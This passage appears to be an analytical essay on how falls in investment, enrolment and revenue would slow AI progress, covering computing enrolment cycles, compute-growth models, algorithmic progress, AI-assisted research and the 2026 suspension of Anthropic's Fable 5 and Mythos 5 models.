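| Bachelor's degrees | 2003–04 | 43% by 2006–07 |
| Doctorates | 2007–08 | 7% in one year |

The doctorate figures come from the association's later surveys, which also cover Canada. Zweben, in *Computing Degree and Enrollment Trends*, reports that the number of doctorates was still at its peak in 2007–08, when undergraduate enrolment was already recovering. Doctorates fell 7% the next year, according to Schaffhauser (2010), in *Computer Science Major Counts Up Second Year in a Row*. The first drop was therefore small and came about seven years after the crash.

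Students were responding partly to what they had heard about the job market. In the Minnesota Daily's *Study shows low national computer science enrollment*, the association's Jay Vegso blames low enrollment on the crash, the perceived threat of jobs moving abroad, and press coverage. Computer science had been through a similar cycle before, when degrees almost quadrupled between 1980 and 1986, to more than 42,000 a year, then fell to around 25,000.

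The economist Richard Freeman explained such cycles in the 1970s. *Does the Recent Increase in Computer Science Degrees Reflect Increased Demand?* (Hunt, 2018) describes the mechanism. When demand for a skill jumps, pay jumps too, because training new workers takes time. Students crowd into the subject without realising that the high pay is temporary. Four years later they graduate at once and push pay below its normal level, which discourages the next group of students. Economists call this a cobweb cycle, after the pattern it makes on a graph of supply and demand.

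The cycles would be milder if students looked further ahead, and Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that to some extent they do. Enrolment in engineering was very sensitive to career prospects, and a model in which students partly anticipate future demand fitted the data reasonably well. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* explains that in this model, students are less likely to start engineering when many others are already studying it. Immigration also reduces the swings. In an appendix on engineers' careers, the National Academies estimate that companies can recruit from abroad within a year if they can get visas.

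*Skills, Majors, and Jobs* (Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues, 2023) gives the best estimate of how degrees in general respond to demand from employers. The paper measures demand for each university's graduates by counting online job advertisements in the places where they tend to live. When demand for a subject rose by 1%, the number of degrees in it rose by about 1.3%, and the response was generally larger over longer periods. Research-intensive universities responded much less, probably because they had less room for extra students. These universities train most future AI researchers, so the number of new researchers may be steadier than the national enrolment figures suggest.

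Students don't always choose subjects for the pay. Hunt found that the number of computer science degrees rose quickly after 2009, although pay in computing was flat. Engineering degrees rose just as much. She attributes the growth to a moderate rise in demand for graduates and to students seeking subjects that would protect them in a recession.

Doctoral students respond more slowly, and the number of places depends on universities' funding as well as on students' hopes. The National Academies point out that research grants create demand for doctoral students to staff projects, whether or not there will be jobs for them afterwards. Foreign students also fill many places. Romer reports that between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates American universities awarded each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 for US citizens and from 4,500 to 9,000 for foreigners.

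The students who avoided computer science after the crash would have finished their doctorates roughly between 2010 and 2016, when neural networks began to produce impressive results. The number of new undergraduates had halved, but that evidently didn't prevent these results. We can't tell whether progress would have been faster with more students, but a field can advance quickly when a few thousand people have a good method and enough computing power.

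### The fall in enrolment in 2026

Computing is losing students again, even though AI companies are richer than ever. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that American computing enrolment fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Total enrolment hardly changed. Computing enrolment had already fallen 8% the year before, according to Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI*.

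Computer science has also lost students at good universities. Stanford awarded almost 14% fewer bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2026, according to Bensen's *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* (2026). MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes colleges that expanded during the boom and now face a bust. At Carleton College in Minnesota, MarketWatch found 73 computer science students in the final year but only 34 in the year below.

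Many people blame AI for taking the jobs that new graduates used to do. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) puts unemployment among recent computing graduates at about 7.1% and reports that graduates in philosophy and art history are more likely to have jobs. If AI is the cause, more useful coding agents bring in more money from investors for AI research but also persuade some potential researchers to study something else.

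However, there are good explanations other than AI for the fall in computer science enrolment. The number of computer science degrees rose from about 56,000 in 2014 to 122,000 in 2024, so a cobweb cycle would probably have produced a fall even without AI. Hollingsworth and Forster also attribute part of the unemployment to these large graduating classes. Advertisements for software jobs peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* describes a study by Light, who lists a weak job market for junior developers, doubts about the value of the degree, poorer preparation in mathematics, changes in immigration and competition from data science. The data can't separate these causes. For graduate students, The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds*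 (2026) also mentions limits on federal loans.

Students are not avoiding AI in general. Eckhardt and Goldschlag grouped degrees by the share of their graduates' usual work that AI could do or help with. Enrolment in the group with the highest share was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in subjects such as engineering more than made up for the decline in computer science. In a poll they cite, 16% of bachelor's students said they had changed subject because of AI, but the poll had no question about whether they had moved towards AI or away from it.

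The fall in computing enrolment will probably have only a small effect on AI research. Of the 122,000 people who received computer science degrees in 2024, only a few thousand are likely to do a doctorate. Those who chose the subject mainly to get a well-paid job are probably the first to leave, and they were less likely to become researchers anyway. Doctoral enrolment across all subjects fell by only 0.5% in 2026, compared with 3.7% for master's degrees, so most of the fall in computing graduate students was probably at master's level. Even if 12% fewer undergraduates eventually meant 12% fewer doctorates, the shortage would not appear until the mid-2030s, when AI systems may be doing much of the research.

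Some of these students could come back if AI became less useful. If companies stopped trusting coding agents, they would need more junior programmers, and computing would again look like a safe choice. But these students would arrive far too late to make up for a sudden loss of funding.

### Motives other than pay

Many researchers care about more than money. Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* compared job offers to new biologists and found that companies that let scientists publish and pursue their own questions could pay them less. AI researchers seem to have similar preferences. When OpenAI began in 2015, it had no product and planned to publish its work. Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders, told Wired that he had turned down offers of two to three times his market value to join. A few people also kept working on neural networks during the AI winters, when there was little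 money in them.

Some researchers also choose an employer because they believe in its mission. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously may explain part of this, but its shares were also an attractive form of pay because the company's value was rising very quickly. SignalFire's figures cannot show which mattered more.

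People with these motives might stay in AI after a large pay cut, which would help research survive a slump. Someone who joined because they expected AI to cure diseases, or feared it would become dangerous, might not care whether office assistants are profitable. But they would have much less reason to stay if progress seemed to have stopped and they came to believe that AI would never be powerful enough to cure diseases or be dangerous.

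## How much would progress slow if investment fell?

If investment fell, AI developers would have less computing power than they had planned and, after a while, fewer researchers. How much this would slow progress depends on whether AI improves mainly because of more computing power or better methods, and on whether developers can find better methods without more computing power.

A common measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. For example, an AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year.

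### A model of slower compute growth

OpenAI's research compute grew at a steady rate from 2018 to 2025, and the time horizon of its models grew at almost the same rate. Two trends can match by coincidence, so Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of how one could cause the other. It starts with

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is the number of operations used to train the model, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. If A doubles, a model performs as if its developer had trained it with twice as many operations. F can be almost any smooth function.

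The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

yearly improvement in A = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that developers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and k is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is k × E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run

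growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

All growth rates here are logarithmic. If experimental compute starts to grow more slowly, algorithms keep improving at the old rate for a while, but the remaining ideas get harder to find and progress slows in line with compute. Whitfill and colleagues think most of this adjustment takes only months, because compute has been growing so fast.

To combine the two equations, suppose that 1% more effective compute (A × C) lengthens the time horizon by γ%, and that training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g. Then

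growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ ÷ β to be 0.95, based on an earlier estimate for OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon's growth rate is 0.45 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.9 times that of compute. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon also halves.

This result requires γ to be the same for small and large models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes trained with the same methods, so differences within a family should come almost entirely from compute. With 30 data points, a single value of γ explained 90.6% of the variation (R-squared) within the groups they compared.

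The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained its large Llama models on the same amount of text as its small ones, which isn't the best use of the extra compute. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949, but a curve with declining returns still fitted slightly better. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and shows signs of declining returns.

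OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025 have compute growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, AI would then first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late. Declining returns to compute would lengthen the delays. In a version of the forecast that includes declining returns, the ability to complete week-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

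The main model's most questionable assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, so extra researchers, whether people or AI systems, make no difference. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers matter about twice as much as experimental compute. In that version, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute, so staff growth contributed less to past progress. This version assumes that hiring continues as before, but a loss of funding would probably slow hiring too.

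### One-off losses and slower growth

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. If compute falls a fraction s below that path and then grows at the old rate, it reaches every later level with the same delay:

delay in years = log(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ log(2.2)

A 4% loss, the figure in the original illustration, causes a delay of about 19 days, and a 20% loss causes a delay of about 3.4 months. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI capabilities are eventually delayed by the same amount, because algorithmic progress depends on compute. The 19-day delay is similar to Christiano's guess that a 2% to 5% change in investment moves AGI by one or two weeks.

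A lasting fall in the growth rate is much more serious. If the logarithmic growth rate halved, growth would fall from 2.2-fold to about 1.5-fold a year, and growth that used to take one year would take two.

| Increase in compute | Time at the old rate | Time at half the rate | Delay from slower growth | Delay from a one-off 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 0.9 years | 3.4 months |
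| Tenfold | 2.9 years | 5.8 years | 2.9 years | 3.4 months |
| Hundredfold | 5.8 years | 11.7 years | 5.8 years | 3.4 months |

These figures are for the stock of chips, which changes more slowly than investment. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and plans to have 220,000 in a year and 484,000 the year after. If it buys 20% fewer chips than planned in the first year, it ends that year with 196,000, which is 11% below plan and about seven and a half weeks behind. If it then buys as many chips as planned in the second year, it ends that year 5% below plan and a little over three weeks behind.

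Compute growth can slow even if investment doesn't fall. If the same developer buys 120,000 chips every year, its stock of chips grows by 120% in the first year, 55% in the second and 35% in the third. Newer chips are faster, which makes up for some of this. Still, if a developer merely stopped increasing its budget, its compute would soon grow much more slowly. Forecasts that hyperscalers' spending will grow by less than 10% in 2028 therefore matter, even though they don't predict a fall.

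The leading developers could keep growing for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million worldwide. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, if the three companies' compute grew fourfold a year, they would be using all of the world's AI chips in a little over three years. Until then, a modest fall in total investment might hardly affect them if they could outbid other buyers. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production allowed.

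### Have better methods mattered more than compute?

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute it used. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes reinforcement learning after the initial training, though someone replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

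Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year, so developers need only a sixth as much compute as a year earlier to reach the same capability. Whitfill and colleagues' data imply about 3.5-fold a year, but the confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

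To measure the gains directly, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of public training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

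That is much less than sixfold, but Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth as many as a run of 10^26. Patel and Han also left out everything that happens after initial training, such as the reinforcement learning that taught models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time these reasoning models arrived, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, so the gain didn't come from better training alone.

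A loss of investment would matter much less if algorithms would improve just as fast without more compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their logarithmic growth rates add. The table compares the cases, again with compute growing 2.2-fold a year.

| Algorithmic progress | Delay from a one-off 20% loss of compute | Slowdown in progress if compute growth halves |
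|---|---|---|
| In proportion to compute | 3.4 months | 50% |
| 3.5-fold a year, whatever happens to compute | 1.3 months | 19% |
| Sixfold a year, whatever happens to compute | 1.0 month | 15% |

How much a fall in investment would slow progress depends less on how fast algorithms improve than on what makes them improve. Even a sixfold yearly improvement would slow in an investment slump if developers needed large amounts of compute to achieve it.

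### Why better methods need compute

Developers use a lot of compute to find them. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though Claude's training runs are modest in size. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million hours on a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and would cost $140 million to $280 million at $2 to $4 an hour. Yet Anthropic's research compute cost $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so most of the money must have gone on something other than a few final training runs.

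Much of it goes on experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic's Sholto Douglas as saying that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a long and expensive run. The article gives Grok 4 as an example of what can happen otherwise. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but it wasn't clearly better than smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps because it lacked their improvements in algorithms.

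Some methods also become valuable only at large scale. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an invented example about "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. It might save 10% at 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. If compute had stopped growing soon after someone invented the method, most of its benefit would never have appeared. Patel and Han similarly argue that model design contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible, since training tends to become unstable or unbearably slow as models grow.

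Davidson thinks this effect is small when companies measure progress from one year to the next. Suppose a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. The new methods then look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, the same methods might look only 2.5 times as efficient. On these invented figures, holding compute fixed for a year would reduce measured algorithmic progress by about a quarter on a log scale. Several years without growth in compute could reduce it by more.

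Estimates of how much research depends on compute predate ChatGPT. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021. They estimated separate elasticities of new ideas with respect to computing power and researchers' skill, and concluded that research at a competitive company using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research. The models were tiny by today's standards, but the finding that compute is unusually important in AI research has held up well.

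More recent work often assumes an elasticity instead of estimating one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress and halving it slows progress by 29%. Models also differ on what would happen if investment only replaced old chips. Progress would continue in Gan's model, as in many others, because the pace depends on how much compute a developer has. It would gradually fade in Whitfill and colleagues' model, where the pace depends on how fast compute is growing. A few years of flat spending would help show which model is closer to the truth, but spending on AI has risen every year since ChatGPT came out.

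### AI that helps with AI research

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which could weaken the link between investment and progress. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

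METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The size of the speed-up is uncertain: Lorica reports estimates from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4-fold when it included other developers' models. METR takes no payment for its work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted parts include the analysis of what might hold progress back (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), which would be especially useful for judging how much a loss of compute would slow progress.

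Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers who get more done with AI also have more ideas to test, so their employer has good reason to buy more compute for experiments, which a comparison of training runs would miss. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%. The pace of progress doubles only if research compute doubles too. When Tadepalli accounts for likely growth in research compute, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. We don't know how much research compute Anthropic added, but Epoch AI found that the company's total compute spending is rising about fourfold a year, which makes Tadepalli's objection plausible.

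In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). It credited the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The companies may really differ, or they may be measuring different things.

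OpenAI's data also show faster progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 of its models predicted unseen text after initial training only. OpenAI's measure of this, log-perplexity (lower is better), fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times as fast afterwards. The text came from OpenAI's own code, so models may have improved less at predicting other kinds of text. The data do not show why progress sped up, but more compute, better data and AI-assisted research could all have contributed.

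### Would AI researchers make investment less important?

Progress would continue after investment fell if AI could keep speeding up its own research on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips do more research, which leads to still better algorithms. Davidson describes the strength of this loop with a number r, usually estimated as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is 1.2, an initial 1% improvement leads to another 1.2%, then 1.44%, and so on, and progress accelerates without any new chips. If r is 0.7, the further gains are 0.7%, 0.49%, and so on, and the total, including the initial 1%, never exceeds about 3.3%.

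The estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI suggest that, with compute fixed, a 1% increase in research labour improves algorithms by about 0.64% (a λ ÷ β of 0.95 multiplied by a labour weight of 0.67). A value below 1 would rule out a runaway acceleration, but the estimates are rough, and a moderately larger value would allow one.

Below the threshold, AI researchers would make progress faster but also more dependent on investment, because they run on chips too. In the version of the model that includes labour,

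growth of A = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth of compute + 0.67 × growth of labour)

If AI does all the research, the amount of labour grows with both compute and algorithmic efficiency. Substituting the sum of those two growth rates for the growth of labour gives

growth of A = 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.64) × growth of compute ≈ 2.6 × growth of compute

The table shows what this implies for long-run algorithmic progress. It assumes that the number of human researchers keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff has.

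| Who does the research | Compute grows 2.2-fold a year | Compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.7-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
| AI | 7.8-fold a year | 2.8-fold a year |

The exact values aren't reliable, since 1.7-fold is well below most estimates of past algorithmic progress. But the contrast doesn't depend much on them. A slump barely affects the number of people already trained to do AI research, while a developer whose researchers are AI systems gets less research labour if it buys fewer chips.

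People and AI now share the work, so a fall in investment would probably have an effect between the two rows. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their compute. If several companies published these figures regularly, it would be much easier to tell whether research is becoming more or less dependent on new chips.

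If r does exceed 1, the timing of a slump would matter more than its size. If investment fell before AI could run the research by itself, that point would come later, perhaps by years if growth stayed low. Progress might not slow much if investment fell afterwards, because developers could continue with the chips they already had.

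## Which ways of making AI less useful would slow development, and what would offset them?

AI might become less useful to customers if companies released it more cautiously, or if governments taxed it or restricted its use. Whether development would then slow depends on who loses revenue, whether someone else gains it, and what developers do with the computing power that customers no longer need.

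### An exchange about restraint

peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022) shared Grace's essay on slowing down AI with the Effective Altruism Forum. In an argument between two people under the post in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, thought Grace had grouped together very different things. He preferred to define slowing down AI as reducing the rate at which its capabilities improve, whether or not anybody deploys the systems. By that definition, a company that releases its models more cautiously isn't necessarily slowing AI down.

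Seo Sanghyeon replied that restraint would slow improvement because it would reduce funding, and asked whether Brundage doubted that funding would fall, doubted that less funding would slow progress, or rejected the argument for some other reason.

Brundage doubted both steps. He argued that cheaper computing power had been important to AI progress but had come mostly from general advances in chips, video games, and ordinary AI products such as speech recognition. Hiring, new algorithms and budgets for computing power were only "somewhat tied" to deploying the most powerful models. DeepMind, for example, had been useful to Google through products such as speech synthesis, and Google reportedly saw it as a long-term investment. Brundage also thought companies could be much more careful without giving up their products, because safety work was short of good ideas and people to carry them out.

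He warned several times that these things might change, and some have. Nvidia now earns far more from data centres than from gaming, so a fall in demand for AI would slow chip improvement much more than it would have in 2022. Budgets have changed less evenly across companies. Alphabet can still pay for research with advertising income, but payments from customers covered Anthropic's research computing costs in the first half of 2026.

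Even Anthropic doesn't depend much on its newest model, though. Ramp provides payment cards to businesses and tracks their AI spending. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model on the market, made up only 11.4% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models in its first full month on sale. Seo's argument is therefore stronger than it was in 2022 if restraint covers most AI products, but still weak if restraint only delays the newest one.

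### Who loses the revenue?

A restriction on one company mostly moves money around the industry, while a restriction on every company can take money out of it.

| How AI becomes less useful | Who loses revenue | Do rivals gain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or liability across a market | Every seller in that market | Only those the rules don't reach |
| A tax on AI output | Every taxed seller | Hosts of untaxed models may gain |
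| One developer removes a capability | That developer | Yes, if customers need the capability |
| One developer keeps its best model internal | That developer | Yes, unless they do the same |
| Consumers boycott one company | That company | Probably |

Rules can hold back a valuable technology for a long time. Grace gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US regulator banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. But that ban stopped the research itself. A rule against using AI for medical diagnosis would probably have a much smaller effect, because developers would lose some income from hospitals but could continue their research.

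Liability, the duty to pay for harm, can make AI less attractive to users but also encourage some kinds of development, such as work on reliability. Suppose an AI system saves a law firm $100 on each contract it reviews, but one contract in a thousand contains a mistake that costs the client $20,000. If the firm has to pay for mistakes, its average gain falls by $20 per contract, to $80. If the developer can halve the number of mistakes for $5 per contract, the firm can pay for the improvement and still gain $85, because mistakes now cost it only $10 per contract. The developer therefore has a reason to make the system more reliable.

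### A tax compared with a loss of quality

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend research on a "token tax", a percentage surcharge on a developer's revenue from selling tokens. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its data centres abroad.

If a developer raises its prices to cover a 10% tax, customers pay 10% more for the same result. A fall in quality can be just as bad for customers but reduce the developer's revenue much less. At a price elasticity of 1.1, customers spend about 1% less in either case. The developer receives all of this spending after a fall in quality, but with the tax, one eleventh goes to the government, so the developer's revenue falls by about 10%. A tax could therefore reduce funding for AI about ten times as much as an equally inconvenient fall in quality.

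The tax Irwin and colleagues have in mind would do far less than this, because it would apply only to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to produce something else. According to Kahn, businesses paying by usage provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax but high for a tax on computing operations. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't buy tokens, so there would be no sale to tax, which is one of the problems they want researchers to solve.

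### Removing a capability

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so anyone who upgraded still got a model that was far better at hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that in early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on a general index of AI progress.

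Moonshot gave up some capability without falling behind its open-weight rivals. But the case is a poor test of the effect on revenue, because Moonshot did not sell a version with the material left in, and most customers don't need an AI that can attack computers. A developer that removed skills programmers use every day would lose many more customers.

Users can also restore abilities that a developer has removed from an open-weight model. Harvey, a legal technology company, trained Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 further for legal work and says the resulting model beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks (Fortune, 2026). Someone with suitable training data could presumably restore hacking skills in the same way.

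### Keeping models inside the company

Axios reported in November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer thought it would be safe to release their companies' strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

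A company that kept its best model to itself would lose little revenue at first, because it could keep selling its older ones. It would lose more as competitors released better models, since a typical leading model loses nearly all its revenue share within a year. If all the leading developers held back their best models, customers would have no better model to switch to. This helps explain why Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, treats slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do.

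Holding back a model might do little to slow development even if revenue fell, because the developer could still use the model for its own research. It might also use the model's answers to train the weaker models it sells. Customers would then see less of the progress, while the developer's researchers, who are best placed to make more of it, would have the strongest AI. Nobody has tested this, because the companies were still discussing the idea in November.

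### Boycotts

A consumer boycott would probably have the smallest effect. If businesses paying by usage provide 80% of Anthropic's revenue, Anthropic would lose about 2% of its revenue if a tenth of its other customers left. A boycott would hurt OpenAI more, since it sells more subscriptions to individuals, but many of the people who left would move to another chatbot.

In the closest recent case to a boycott, the US Department of War said it had moved two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Presumably most of that work went to other AI companies. A boycott could slow development more if it led to new laws or discouraged researchers from joining the industry, but that effect would not come from lost sales.

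### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

The US government came close to testing what happens when a leading developer loses its best products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most capable models, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to them, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, but at first the government cleared Mythos 5 only for US organisations.

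Anthropic's annualised revenue kept growing, passing $47 billion in May (AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*) and $65 billion in July (Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*). Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points, to 39.5%.

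A temporary loss might not show up in these figures, because Ramp counts a business as a customer even if it spends less than before. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, which also uses card payments, reports that Anthropic "retook the lead" in spending from OpenAI in July, so OpenAI must have been ahead among Slash's customers in June.

But the loss can't have been very large. At an annual rate of $55 billion, Anthropic would sell about $2.9 billion in 19 days. If Fable 5 would have made up 11.4% of those sales, as it did among Ramp's customers after its return, its absence cost at most about $330 million. The true loss was probably much smaller, because many customers would have used another Claude model in the meantime. Claude Code, Anthropic's popular coding product, ran on its Opus and Sonnet models, which the order didn't affect.

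Anthropic's growth slowed after Fable 5 was withdrawn. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after growing 144% in the second. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that this was the first quarter in which Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue than in the quarter before. But Fable 5 returned on the first day of the third quarter, so the withdrawal could only have contributed to the slowdown by damaging customers' trust.

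There are better explanations. Mowshowitz blames a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', as well as problems with data retention for Fable 5. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Meanwhile, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% during part of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, after it launched GPT-5.6 in July, according to a report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. This looks like ordinary competition between companies, with no sign that businesses were losing interest in AI.

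### Did the withdrawal affect funding?

Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion just before the order. The day after the order, Fortune (2026) suggested that investors might become less keen to buy Anthropic's shares if the government kept singling out its models. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the damage by forecasting the same outcomes before and after the order. Its central forecasts hardly changed, but the bad outcomes became worse or more likely (*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast*, 2026).

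| Forecast | Before the order | During the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of selling shares to the public by 21 May 2027 | About 88% | About 78% |
| Market value 90 days after the sale, central forecast | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Market value 90 days after the sale, low end of the range | $750 billion | $627 billion |

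FutureSearch attributes the rise in the central valuation to SpaceX's successful share sale, not to the order. The low end fell because investors had learned that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product at short notice. FutureSearch raised the low end to about $720 billion when the government lifted the order. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they illustrate how a restriction can make funding harder to get even if customers spend as much as before.

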